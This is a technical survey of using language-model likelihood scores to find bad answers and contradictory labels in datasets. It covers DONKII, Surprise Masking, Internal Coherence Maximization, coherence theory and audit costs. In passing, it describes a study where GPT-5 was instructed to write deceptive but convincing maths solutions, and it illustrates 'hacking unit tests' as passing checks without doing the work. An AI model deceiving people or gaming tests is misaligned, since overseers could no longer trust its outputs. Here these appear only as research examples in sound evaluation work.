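Their own explanation is that perplexity has two parts. *Inherent perplexity* reflects how familiar the model is with the question and its correct answer, and *matching perplexity* is whatever a wrong answer adds. They stress that the split is conceptual, and nobody can measure the second part directly without knowing the correct answer. They estimate it by comparison with similar examples:

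1. Take an example that a selection method has proposed as a demonstration.
2. Find its four nearest neighbours, using a small language model's numerical representations of the texts.
3. Compute the perplexity of all five and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. If the example falls in the worse half, replace it with its nearest neighbour from the better half.

Suppose a correctly answered mathematics problem has a perplexity of 14 and its neighbours have 12, 13, 15 and 16. A wrongly answered household question has a perplexity of 9 and its neighbours have 5, 6, 6 and 7. The mathematics problem looks worse if perplexities are compared across the whole dataset. When each example is compared only with its neighbours, the household question looks worse because it has the highest perplexity in its group, while the mathematics problem is in the middle of its own.

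The method helped most when the wrong answers were irrelevant to the question. In one test, 60% of the answers in a set of science questions were swapped for irrelevant ones, and the original demonstrations were those most similar to the test question. The method raised Llama 2 7B's exact-match accuracy from 29.31% to 48.06%. With plausible wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy rose from 49.47% to 56.32%. On clean data, replacing demonstrations sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, from 20.25% to 19.19% on one set of factual questions.

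Gao and colleagues also tried choosing the candidates with the lowest perplexity from a pool of 100, regardless of similarity. Local ranking did better on average in most conditions and took about a fifth of the time, but it scored lower when 60% of the answers were irrelevant (27.86% against 30.17%). Local ranking assumes that most of an example's neighbours are correct, which is consistent with this result. In a separate test on four datasets, its benefit shrank from about 10 points at 60% irrelevant noise to 0.92 points at 90%. It also gave little benefit with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, perhaps because small models are worse at identifying which examples should be equally hard.

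These figures don't measure precision or recall for finding bad answers, and the scoring prompts contained no demonstrations. The replacement rule would also work poorly for flagging bad answers, because roughly half of all examples fall in the worse half of their neighbourhood even when every answer is correct. That does little harm when the aim is to pick a few good demonstrations, but a reviewer looking for errors would have to read about half the dataset. Subtracting the neighbours' median log-perplexity from the example's own would at least give a ranking, though Gao and colleagues did not test this.

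### The Donkii benchmark

For direct evidence on finding bad free-text answers, the best source is a benchmark from Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *DONKII*. It covers instruction-tuning data, which pairs instructions with the outputs a model should learn to produce. They obtained errors from three collections:

- *P3* turns older language datasets into instructions by means of templates. The researchers planted errors in 20 tasks by emptying outputs, swapping them between examples, replacing them with text from a weak model, or cutting prompts in half. This gave 12,237 bad examples and as many good ones.
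- *Super-Natural Instructions* went through peer review in public. The researchers compared the versions before and after the final round and kept 17 tasks in which three annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had been wrong. This gave 585 bad examples and 1,088 good ones.
- *Alpaca* contains 52,000 examples written by a language model, and volunteers later corrected many of them. Three of the researchers compared 300 originals with similar examples from the corrected version, which gave 146 bad examples and 173 good ones.

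They fine-tuned T5 language models on each collection and recorded the probability of every output token during training. From these probabilities they computed four scores: perplexity, the average token probability, the lowest token probability, and the average gap in probability between the recorded token and the most likely alternative. This is not an in-context audit, because the models were being trained on the answers they scored, but all four scores would also work with in-context probabilities.

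The table gives average precision, which summarises precision over the whole ranking. A random ranking would have an average precision roughly equal to the fraction of examples that are bad. Each score's result is for the model size where that score did best.

| Collection | Random order | Perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 (planted errors) | 50.0 | 76.1 | 84.3 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 34.9 | 33.4 | 48.1 |
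| Alpaca | 45.1 | 54.5 | 55.4 |

Average probability did best on every collection. It beat random order by 34 points on planted errors and by 10 to 13 points on real ones. Perplexity did worse than random on Super-Natural Instructions at all four model sizes, and the lowest token probability was close to random or below it in most tests.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues do not explain why plain probabilities work better than perplexity, but the logarithm is a likely cause. One very rare token can dominate an average of logarithms, but can lower an average of *n* probabilities by at most 1/*n*. In the burning-oil example, the correct answer, "Clap a lid on it", has an average probability of 0.56 and moves ahead of "Pour water over the flames", which has 0.52. The long wrong answer still scores higher than both, at 0.70.

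Larger T5 models were not consistently better. The smallest did best on P3 and Alpaca but was worse than random on Super-Natural Instructions, where the second-largest did best. The largest of the four sizes had the lowest average. The researchers suggest starting with the second-smallest.

Scores also depended on the type of error. On Alpaca, average probability scored 72.2 for instructions that lacked necessary information (48.0 at random) and 62.6 for incorrect outputs (37.0 at random), but each figure is based on 13 bad examples. It scored 49.8 (48.4 at random) for stray text such as leftover placeholders, the largest group. The benchmark leaves out toxicity and safety problems, which the researchers thought needed specialised work.

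Many of the real errors affected whole tasks, such as when someone had reversed "yes" and "no" throughout. Ranking the tasks in Super-Natural Instructions by their median score gave an average precision of 69.3 with perplexity, which was the best score this time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 48.1 for ranking examples, because ranking tasks is a different problem, but the approach suits datasets assembled from many sources.

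### Surprise Masking and anomalies inside a text

Sometimes the bad part of an example is a short passage, such as a password in otherwise useful code. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) look for such passages with a public language model that has never seen the private data. They slide a window, often four tokens wide, along the text and compute the average negative log-likelihood of its tokens, given everything before them. A window counts as surprising if this average is above a threshold. Its tokens stay in the text, but the new model is not trained to predict them.

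The OpenAI researchers tested this on code containing 100 invented private values, each repeated 100 times. After fine-tuning, they gave the model roughly the first three quarters of each value and sampled 128 continuations. Without masking, at least one continuation came close to the hidden remainder for 66.3% of the values. With masking at the strictest threshold, this fell to 2.3%, and the model solved at least as many coding tasks as before. Masking the same number of tokens at random gave little protection.

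The method succeeds largely because its false alarms do little harm. If it masks an unusual but harmless variable name, the model loses only a few tokens of training data. When Tyagi and colleagues instead discarded every record that contained a flagged token, only 293 of 11,250 records remained, although 1,250 had contained no private value. The model then solved only 28.0% of coding tasks, compared with 66.9% with masking. An auditor who flags a long answer because of its most surprising passage can likewise expect many false alarms.

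The method was also weaker when the aim was to delete the private text itself. On credentials in real code, its AUC was 0.900 but its F1 was only 0.471, because any single threshold also flagged a lot of ordinary code. On a broad collection of personal information, its F1 was 0.280, compared with 0.785 for a classifier trained for the task. The method did better at finding useless lines of code that an attacker had inserted, with an F1 of 0.639. An earlier perplexity method had reported 0.240, on a dataset that Tyagi and colleagues had to reconstruct.

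They then measured how well surprise separated unwanted from ordinary content in eleven settings. The scoring rules differ between rows, and the credentials figure uses a different version of the score.

| Content to find | AUC |
|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1.00 |
| Useless code inserted by an attacker | 0.99 |
| Unsafe medical advice | 0.89 |
| Private values planted in code | 0.88 |
| Credentials in real code | 0.80 |
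| Individual programmers' habits | 0.78 |
| Personal information in mixed text | 0.66 |
| Insecure code | 0.66 |
| Identifying details in transcripts | 0.57 |
| Statements that a disclosure policy forbids | 0.53 |
| Fabricated citations | 0.50 |

Likelihood here detects unfamiliar text. Random passwords are both unfamiliar and unwanted, so the method finds them. Fabricated citations have plausible authors and the usual format, and the score detects them no better than chance. Insecure code can look much like any other code. The perfect result for financial advice may be partly due to style, since the safe answers were machine-written rewrites of the risky ones.

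Tyagi and colleagues recommend checking the separation on a small labelled sample before relying on it. In nine of the eleven settings, the AUC on such a sample was within 0.03 of the AUC on the data itself. For the disclosure policies, the AUC was 0.74 on the sample of 22 synthetic documents and 0.53 on the real documents.

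## Can the scores show that a dataset's labels contradict one another?

A label may score badly because it contradicts another label, but one example's score can't show that. An auditor can instead measure how well all the labels in a dataset fit together.

The most developed way to detect contradictory labels comes from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that Wen and colleagues designed to create labels rather than check them. ICM starts without human labels and searches for the set of labels in which a base model can most easily predict each label from the others.

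### Mutual predictability and logical conflicts

*Mutual predictability* is the sum of the leave-one-out scores over a whole labelled dataset:

mutual predictability = Σ log P(label *i* | input *i*, all the other labelled examples)

The sum is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can pick up from the examples. It is also high when every label is the same, because a model that has just read a hundred "True" labels will predict another. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues subtract a count of logical conflicts:

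U = α × mutual predictability − number of conflicts

The researchers describe the function behind this count as a check on whether two labels are consistent. They subtract its total as a penalty, so it must equal 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and reply A can't be both better and worse than reply B. Counting these contradictions doesn't require a language model. The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

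They illustrate the score with four statements, each to be labelled true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks that code does what it should, and hacking them means passing them without doing the work. The table compares four ways of labelling these statements. The probabilities are invented and, for simplicity, are the same for all four labels in each row.

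| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Conflicts | U with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0 | −32.5 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.98 | −0.08 | 4 | −8.0 |

The labels in the third row break no logical rule, but they mark both honesty and cheating on tests as harmless. No ordinary idea of harmlessness covers both, so only mutual predictability can detect the contradiction. Every label in the second row is wrong, yet the row scores much better than the third because the model can follow a reversed rule almost as easily as the right one.

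The last row has the best score despite two pairs of contradictory labels. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the penalty is 4. With α at 50, a gain of 0.08 in mutual predictability cancels it. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many inconsistent labels, so they added a step that repairs conflicts directly.

### How the search works

Trying every possible labelling is out of the question for thousands of examples. ICM builds one up gradually:

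1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick an example, whether or not it already has a label, and assign the label that the model finds most probable given the others. The search favours unlabelled examples that share a logical rule with labelled ones.
3. If the new label clashes with an existing one, try every consistent combination of labels for that pair and keep the one with the highest U.
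4. Keep the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T).
5. Go back to step 2.

T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. When a change lowers U by 5, the search keeps it 61% of the time at T = 10, but less than 1% of the time at T = 1. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search leave a poor labelling that no single change would improve. Repairing conflicts before comparing scores also helps, because a correct new label can then displace earlier wrong ones that agree with each other.

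The search starts with eight random labels as a compromise between starting with none and labeling every example. With none, the model can't identify the task and its labels are close to random. When Wen and colleagues started with random labels on every example, or with the model's own predictions, the search often got stuck.

### How good the labels are

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on 2,048 to 2,560 examples labelled by ICM and measured their accuracy on other examples. They compared this with the accuracy of models trained on "golden" labels (the benchmark's own correct answers) or on ordinary human labels.

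| Task | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |

Each human label for Alpaca came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. ICM's advantage on Alpaca suggests that single annotations contain many errors or idiosyncratic choices, but it doesn't show which annotations have them.

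The TruthfulQA figure overstates how well ICM would work in an audit, because the method used information that an auditor would not have. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who re-examined ICM in January 2026, point out that its consistency rule for this dataset relied on the true labels. If two answers to a question had the same true label, they had to receive the same predicted label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Once the model labels one of these false, the rule requires it to label the others false too.

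In a larger test, Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with a variant of ICM that trains on folds of the data instead of placing the labels in a prompt. They used these labels to train a reward model (a model that scores replies) from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They then trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the human-label one, partly because only the human-label model did much better than chance on two difficult test sets.

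The researchers also tested which parts of ICM mattered:

- **Logical consistency.** Without it, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search almost always ended by giving everything the same label.
- **Bad starting labels.** When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell moderately, because later steps corrected many of them.
- **Equally accurate random errors.** The researchers corrupted correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as ICM's. As demonstrations, ICM's labels always worked substantially better.

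*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found that random errors have the same effect with survey questions. A model predicted how people of a given country or political party would answer. Its accuracy was about eight points higher with ICM's labels as demonstrations than with equally accurate but less coherent labels. On the questions about countries, the less coherent labels did no better than no demonstrations.

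Two datasets with the same error rate can therefore have very different mutual predictability, so the total can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. These results could also arise without coherence bringing labels closer to the truth, because ICM's mistakes are ones the model tends to make anyway, and putting them in a prompt may do little further harm. Wen and colleagues similarly suspect that their labels match the model's own understanding of the task better than random errors do.

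### Simpler procedures that match it

Shrivastava and colleagues asked how much of ICM's success depends on optimising mutual predictability. They tested several cheaper procedures on the same datasets, and found two ingredients most useful. One was enforcing logical consistency. The other was *bootstrapping*, in which the model's predictions from one round become the demonstrations for the next:

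1. Have the model label a random subset of the data with no demonstrations.
2. Put eight of those predictions in each prompt, half of them "true" and half "false", and label another subset.
3. Use 128 of the new predictions as demonstrations for the final task.

With consistency enforced after each round, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between using no demonstrations and using many correct ones. Fine-tuning on labels made in a similar way closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. Selecting only the most confident predictions at each round added little. Bootstrapping uses mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label depends on earlier ones, but it never computes the total mutual predictability.

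Even random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single demonstration with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of what correct demonstrations achieved. If the labels in the prompt hardly affect the model's choice, a low leave-one-out score mostly means that the recorded label conflicts with what the model had already learned about good replies, so it is weak evidence that the label contradicts others in the dataset. Correct labels mattered more on the maths data, where accuracy reached about 68% with them but peaked at about 61% with random ones. Since log-likelihood can change when accuracy doesn't, an auditor could test whether labels affect the scores by shuffling the demonstrations' labels and measuring how much the scores change.

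Another limit appeared with larger datasets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on correct labels rose by about 10 percentage points. The procedures that need less compute mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. A large set of correct labels apparently teaches the model things it can't infer without them, so an auditor who replaced every label the model scored as unlikely could remove that information.

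It is also unclear how reliably ICM works. One of Wen's co-authors independently reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code. But when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. They confirmed their settings with the original researchers, and say others had similar trouble. Without correct labels to compare against, a user would not have known when to stop.

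### Two ways to turn it into an audit

The more cautious audit scores the recorded labels without changing them. The auditor counts the logical conflicts, computes every leave-one-out score, and sends the conflicting pairs and the lowest-scoring examples to reviewers. If the logical rule is right, each conflicting pair contains at least one wrong label. For other suspicious labels, the auditor could flip one at a time and recompute U. A flip changes the scores of the other examples as well as the example's own, so it would show whether a label makes the others harder to predict.

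A dataset's labels can have no logical conflicts and still include many mistakes. Wen and colleagues paid five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The labels for 48 training pairs had no logical conflicts but were only 53.8% accurate, close to the 50% expected from guessing. ICM's labels for the same task, used as demonstrations, led to almost 80% accuracy on test pairs.

The more ambitious audit starts the search from the recorded labels instead of eight random ones, and lists the labels that change. Because the search is partly random, the auditor would run it several times and rank examples by how often their labels changed. Wen and colleagues had trouble with fully labelled starting points, which suggests that this search could also get stuck. Recorded labels should be a much better start than random ones, but the search might well leave a group of wrong labels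 unchanged if they are consistent with one another.

Running ICM from scratch and flagging every disagreement avoids that problem but produces many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 true-or-false labels are wrong, and ICM labels 90% of examples correctly, whether or not the recorded label is right. It would flag 45 of the bad labels and 95 of the good ones, so its precision would be 32%. If ICM were right 68% of the time, roughly the level of the Alpaca models, it would flag 34 bad labels and 304 good ones, and its precision would fall to 10%.

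Neither Wen and colleagues nor the later studies of ICM described here measured precision or recall for any of these audits. Mahbub and colleagues came closest by testing whether labels with low scores are worth checking. They took the three countries where ICM had done worst and split each country's survey questions into four folds. In each fold, they found the question whose label had the lowest leave-one-out score, supplied the correct answer, and ran ICM again with that answer fixed. They compared this with choosing the question at random or by active learning, which picks the most informative examples to label. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions.

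| Country | Lowest leave-one-out score | Active learning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

Choosing the questions with the lowest scores worked best in all three countries, but the test was very small, with four correct answers per country and one random seed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points after those four answers, which suggests that they led the search to a different overall labelling rather than just correcting four mistakes. For Indonesia, choosing questions at random produced more accurate labels on the training questions (81% against 75%) but did worse on held-out ones. The labels under review were also ICM's own, and human annotators make different mistakes. The study doesn't report how many of the low-scoring labels were wrong.

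*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to scoring existing answers. GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics. It wrote honest solutions for some groups and, as instructed, wrong but convincing ones for others. A far weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored them. Judged separately, the deceptive solutions received higher probabilities than the honest ones. But the honest solutions raised one another's probabilities more than the deceptive ones did, and a score based on this effect favoured the honest groups. This is encouraging because the weaker model could hardly have checked the mathematics. However, every group was either entirely honest or entirely deceptive, so the experiment doesn't show that the score can find one bad answer among several good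 ones.

### Why coherent labels need not be true

Mutual predictability is higher when labels follow a rule that the model can recognise and apply, even if the rule is false. If annotators share a popular misconception, their labels may be highly coherent, and an audit would then flag the few correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect such methods to elicit a very capable model's knowledge, since some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong. When Mahbub and colleagues fixed the correct answers for their three countries, accuracy rose but the coherence score fell.

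The search can also miss a rule that the labels follow consistently. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the preferred one always contained the word "sun". ICM did no better than chance at recovering these preferences, because a base model's concept of a good poem has no particular connection to the sun and ICM had no labels from which to learn the rule. A feature's *salience* is how readily a model picks it up as the rule behind the labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that related methods often follow the most salient feature even when the prompt specifies another.

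An auditor who ran ICM from scratch on the poems would flag about half of a perfectly consistent dataset. Scoring the recorded labels as they stand might work much better, because the demonstrations would all favour the sun and the model could notice the pattern. Auditors therefore have a good reason to leave the recorded labels in the prompt when a dataset follows a company's own policy or an unusual set of guidelines. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's website, accepts that people still have to specify the task, because the algorithm gives them limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

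Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic about coherence. They argue that pretraining has already exposed the model to many facts, so most labellings that are coherent but false will be improbable under the model. Their argument requires the true labelling as a whole to be more coherent than a typical one drawn from the model, though the true answer to each question need not be the most likely one under the model. If this condition fails, they say, the search may return labels that are coherent but false. An auditor can't verify the condition without knowing the true labels, and it is least likely to hold on topics where the model's training data was sparse or biased.

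### Mutual predictability and joint likelihood

Qiu and colleagues define coherence slightly differently from Wen and colleagues. Their version is the joint log-likelihood of all the labels, which the model builds up one label at a time:

joint log-likelihood = log P(label 1) + log P(label 2 | label 1) + log P(label 3 | labels 1 and 2) + …

Each label's probability depends on its example's input. Mutual predictability also conditions each label on all the others, including later ones. In an ideal model, the joint log-likelihood doesn't depend on the order of the labels. Language models are sensitive to order, so for them this is only approximately true.

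Suppose, for example, that a dataset contains two near-copies of one question, and a model gives a probability of 0.70 to both being labelled safe, 0.28 to both being labelled unsafe, and 0.01 to each of the two mixed labellings.

| Labels | Joint log-likelihood | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| both safe | −0.36 | −0.03 |
| both unsafe | −1.27 | −0.07 |
| one safe, one unsafe | −4.61 | −7.63 |

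Both measures penalise the contradiction, and mutual predictability does so more heavily because each label lowers the other's score. But mutual predictability hardly distinguishes between the two consistent labellings. Once one copy is marked "unsafe" in the context, the model gives the same label a high probability on the other, so two wrong labels can each make the other likely. The joint log-likelihood also includes the probability of the first label without the other copy in context, and it is 0.92 higher for "both safe".

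That advantage matters less in a large dataset. After enough examples, a model has learned the rule and more demonstrations barely change its predictions, a condition that Qiu and colleagues call informational saturation. The two measures then give their highest scores to similar labellings. Statisticians use a comparable shortcut called pseudo-likelihood when a joint probability is hard to compute, replacing it with the probability of each part given the rest. The shortcut is riskiest for an audit when the dataset contains near-copies, because a few of them can raise one another's scores however large the dataset is. Removing near-copies of an example from its own prompt would reduce this effect, but it would also hide real contradictions between them.

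The joint likelihood also connects coherence to compression. A labelling with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to describe, so a coherent labelling is one with a short description. Qiu and colleagues use this to bound how far a labelling's accuracy on *N* randomly chosen examples with known answers can differ from its accuracy on the whole dataset. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

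√[(2 × description length in bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*]

A set of 1,000 labels with a typical probability of 0.9 each takes 152 bits. If an expert checks 200 of them and δ is 0.05, the bound is 88 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. For a dataset whose labels are already fixed, an ordinary random sample of 200 gives a margin of about 7 points. The theorem's bound is much wider because it covers every labelling a search might choose.

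Their main theorem is that a prior as close as possible to the process that generated the data gives the best lower bound on accuracy in the worst case. In practice, the best substitute for such a prior is a pretrained model. They warn that this doesn't make coherence the best method in typical cases, and they haven't compared it directly with alternatives.

Their experiments also show that a search for coherence can go too far. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrite its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds, with its other answers visible each time. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, despite outnumbering them three to one. When asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually answered, "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this setup because it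 showed the effect most clearly, and two other setups gave less consistent results. An auditor who lets a search rewrite a dataset likewise risks making its answers more alike without making them more accurate.

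## How much of a dataset fits in the context, and what does an audit cost?

A literal leave-one-out score uses every other labelled example as a demonstration. For a dataset of 50,000 examples averaging 200 tokens each, every prompt would contain about 10 million tokens, and the whole audit would process 500 billion. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for one of the company's strongest models, which is enough for 4,610 of these examples, or 9% of the dataset. An auditor therefore has to score each label against a sample of the others, and the choice of sample affects the cost and the kinds of problem the audit can find.

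### Fresh prompts and shared contexts

If the auditor uses 100 demonstrations per prompt and draws a new random set for every example, each prompt has 101 examples and 20,200 tokens, so 50,000 prompts total 1.01 billion tokens. OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens for its mid-priced model GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, so the audit would cost $2,020.

Most of that work is avoidable if every prompt begins with the same 100 demonstrations. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, called key-value states, which it uses when processing later tokens. Prompt caching stores these states so that later requests can reuse them. The model then processes the 20,000-token context once and each of the 50,000 new examples once, or about 10 million tokens in all.

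OpenAI still charges for cached tokens, at a tenth of the normal rate on most of its recent models and a twentieth on a few of the newest. The 50,000 requests would read a billion cached tokens in total, so on GPT-6 Sol the audit would cost $200 for cached tokens and $20 for new ones. Someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't pay this fee, but the stored states take up memory, and the model still has to compare every new token with them.

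The cache only works for the part of a prompt that exactly matches the beginning of an earlier one, so removing the 50th demonstration or swapping it with another means recomputing everything from that point on. The example being scored should therefore come last. An auditor who won't reuse any prompts should also switch off automatic caching, because OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal rate to write tokens to the cache.

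The models with the largest context windows may not provide the log-probabilities an audit needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever a model's reasoning is on. Reasoning can be turned off on GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor can't compute these scores with Astra.

### What sharing gives up

A shared context makes every score depend on the same 100 labels. If three of them are wrong, they distort all 50,000 scores in a similar way, so averaging over the dataset doesn't remove the error. Drawing a new random context for each score would spread the effect of the wrong labels more evenly.

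The 100 demonstrations also can't be scored in their own context, because the model could copy their labels, as smaller models did in the label-in-a-haystack experiments by Chochlakis and colleagues. A second shared context, used only to score these 100 examples, avoids this and costs about 50 cents on GPT-6 Sol.

Coverage is a bigger problem, even with fresh random prompts. If two examples contradict each other, the chance that the first is among the second's 100 random demonstrations is 100 in 49,999, or 0.2%. Either example could appear in the other's prompt, so the chance of a direct comparison is about 0.4%. If the dataset had 1,000 contradictory pairs, the audit would directly compare about four of them. For a 50% chance that a given example's prompts include the one it contradicts, the audit would need 347 random prompts for every example, or about 350 billion tokens in total.

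Widespread contradictions are easier to find. If 5% of the dataset follows a conflicting labelling rule, 100 random demonstrations will include about five examples of it. A random context is therefore suited to finding labels that break the dataset's general rule, but it will miss nearly all isolated contradictory pairs.

When a contradictory example does appear in the prompt, it can have a large effect. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and measured the probability a model gave the right code. With 2,048 tokens of similar sentences about other things, the code's log-likelihood under a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by only 0.03. With one sentence giving the river a different code, it fell by 1.37, which cuts the probability to about a quarter. With six or more such sentences, it fell by 3.45.

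Liu's explanation is that a model divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in its context. Thousands of dissimilar tokens take little of it, but a few near-copies of the relevant sentence can take half. This is encouraging for an audit, where the auditor wants the model to attend to near-copies with different labels. But the models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, and the conflicting sentences repeated the same word, whereas two contradictory examples in a real dataset may share hardly any wording.

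### Retrieving, grouping and rotating

Retrieval makes a useful comparison more likely by choosing demonstrations that resemble the example being scored. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the auditor picks the examples whose lists are closest. With eight of these examples in each prompt, the audit processes 90 million tokens and costs $180, less than it costs with the shared context.

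The neighbours bias the model toward whatever they have in common. They may contain the same mistake, or nearly all belong to one class, as happened with the hateful tweets that Kang and colleagues retrieved. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that choosing demonstrations by similarity of meaning also fails on tasks where the labels depend on reasoning, perhaps because two problems about trains can need quite different mathematics. Because every prompt has different demonstrations, the auditor also has to recompute the correction for favoured labels each time, which adds about a third to the cost even with caching.

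Grouping brings similar examples together with less compute. The auditor sorts the dataset into 500 groups of 100 related examples, splits each group in half, and uses each half as the shared context for the other. Two contradictory examples in the same group have a 51% chance of landing in opposite halves, and repeating the audit with a second random split raises the chance of this happening at least once to about 76%. But a group may differ greatly from the dataset as a whole. If 95 of the 100 messages in a group about poisons are correctly labelled unsafe, the model will assign a high probability to that label for the other five, and the correct "safe" label on a harmless question about rat bait may get a low likelihood.

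An auditor can also average each example's score over several random contexts, which makes the result less dependent on any one set of demonstrations. The spread between contexts shows which scores are unstable. But ten contexts still include only 1,000 demonstrations, or 2% of the dataset, and cost ten times as much as one. Comparing every example with every other would take 500 contexts and about $110,000. Averaging also favours the majority's rule, so labels that consistently follow a minority rule will keep scoring badly however many contexts the auditor adds.

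The table compares these designs for the same 50,000 examples at GPT-6 Sol's prices.

| Design | Newly processed tokens | Cached tokens read | Cost | Chance that a prompt includes one particular other example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random prompt for each example | 1.01 billion | 0 | $2,020 | 0.2% |
| One shared random context | 10 million | 1 billion | $220 | 0.2% |
| Ten shared random contexts | 100 million | 10 billion | $2,200 | 2% over all ten |
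| Eight nearest neighbours | 90 million | 0 | $180 | High for near-copies, close to zero for the rest |
| Groups of 100, half against half | 20 million | 490 million | $143 | 51% within a group, zero outside it |
| Shared context plus eight neighbours | 90 million | 1 billion | $380 | As for neighbours, plus 0.2% |

The last design puts the cached random demonstrations first, then the neighbours, then the example, so each prompt covers both the general rule and the closest cases. *AdapShot* (2026) credits Golchin and colleagues with combining retrieval and cached demonstrations this way to save computation. At $380, this design looks like the best use of a moderate budget, though they aimed to improve predictions rather than find bad labels.

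An open-weight model can reduce the token count further. One pass over a block of 100 labelled examples gives the probability of each label given the examples before it. The logs of these probabilities sum to the joint log-likelihood that Qiu and colleagues use to measure coherence. Scoring the whole dataset this way takes 10 million tokens, and ten passes with the examples reshuffled take 100 million, a tenth of what fresh prompts take. The first few examples in each block have almost no demonstrations before them, so the auditor should discard their scores or compare them only with scores from the same position.

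### How many demonstrations can a model use?

Prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations are now common in research. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) lists several studies that put an entire dataset in the prompt. The gains from adding demonstrations depend heavily on the task.

With two labels, the gains from adding demonstrations level off early. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested models on detecting advertisements for illegal goods and services, and found little benefit beyond 16 to 32 demonstrations when the model only had to separate these advertisements from other text. When it had to sort them into many categories, accuracy was still rising at 128 demonstrations. That makes sense, because 128 demonstrations over 40 categories is only about three per category. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested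 five small models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring the permitted labels by probability as an audit would. A few demonstrations that covered every class worked as well as or better than larger sets. When there was only one demonstration, its label significantly affected most models' accuracy.

More demonstrations helped some models far more than others. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), which covers tabular data, going from 8 to 512 demonstrations raised accuracy by about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 4.7% for GPT-5-mini. o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512. A model trained to learn from long lists of demonstrations gained over 15% and kept improving up to 1,024 on most tasks.

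Extra demonstrations can also hurt performance. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of demonstrations grew, dropping sharply past 900 even in the larger models. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) found that, on one sentence-pair dataset, Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the tested models with 4 demonstrations and the worst with 128. Other models didn't show this decline, and tasks with long free-text answers tended to keep benefiting from more demonstrations.

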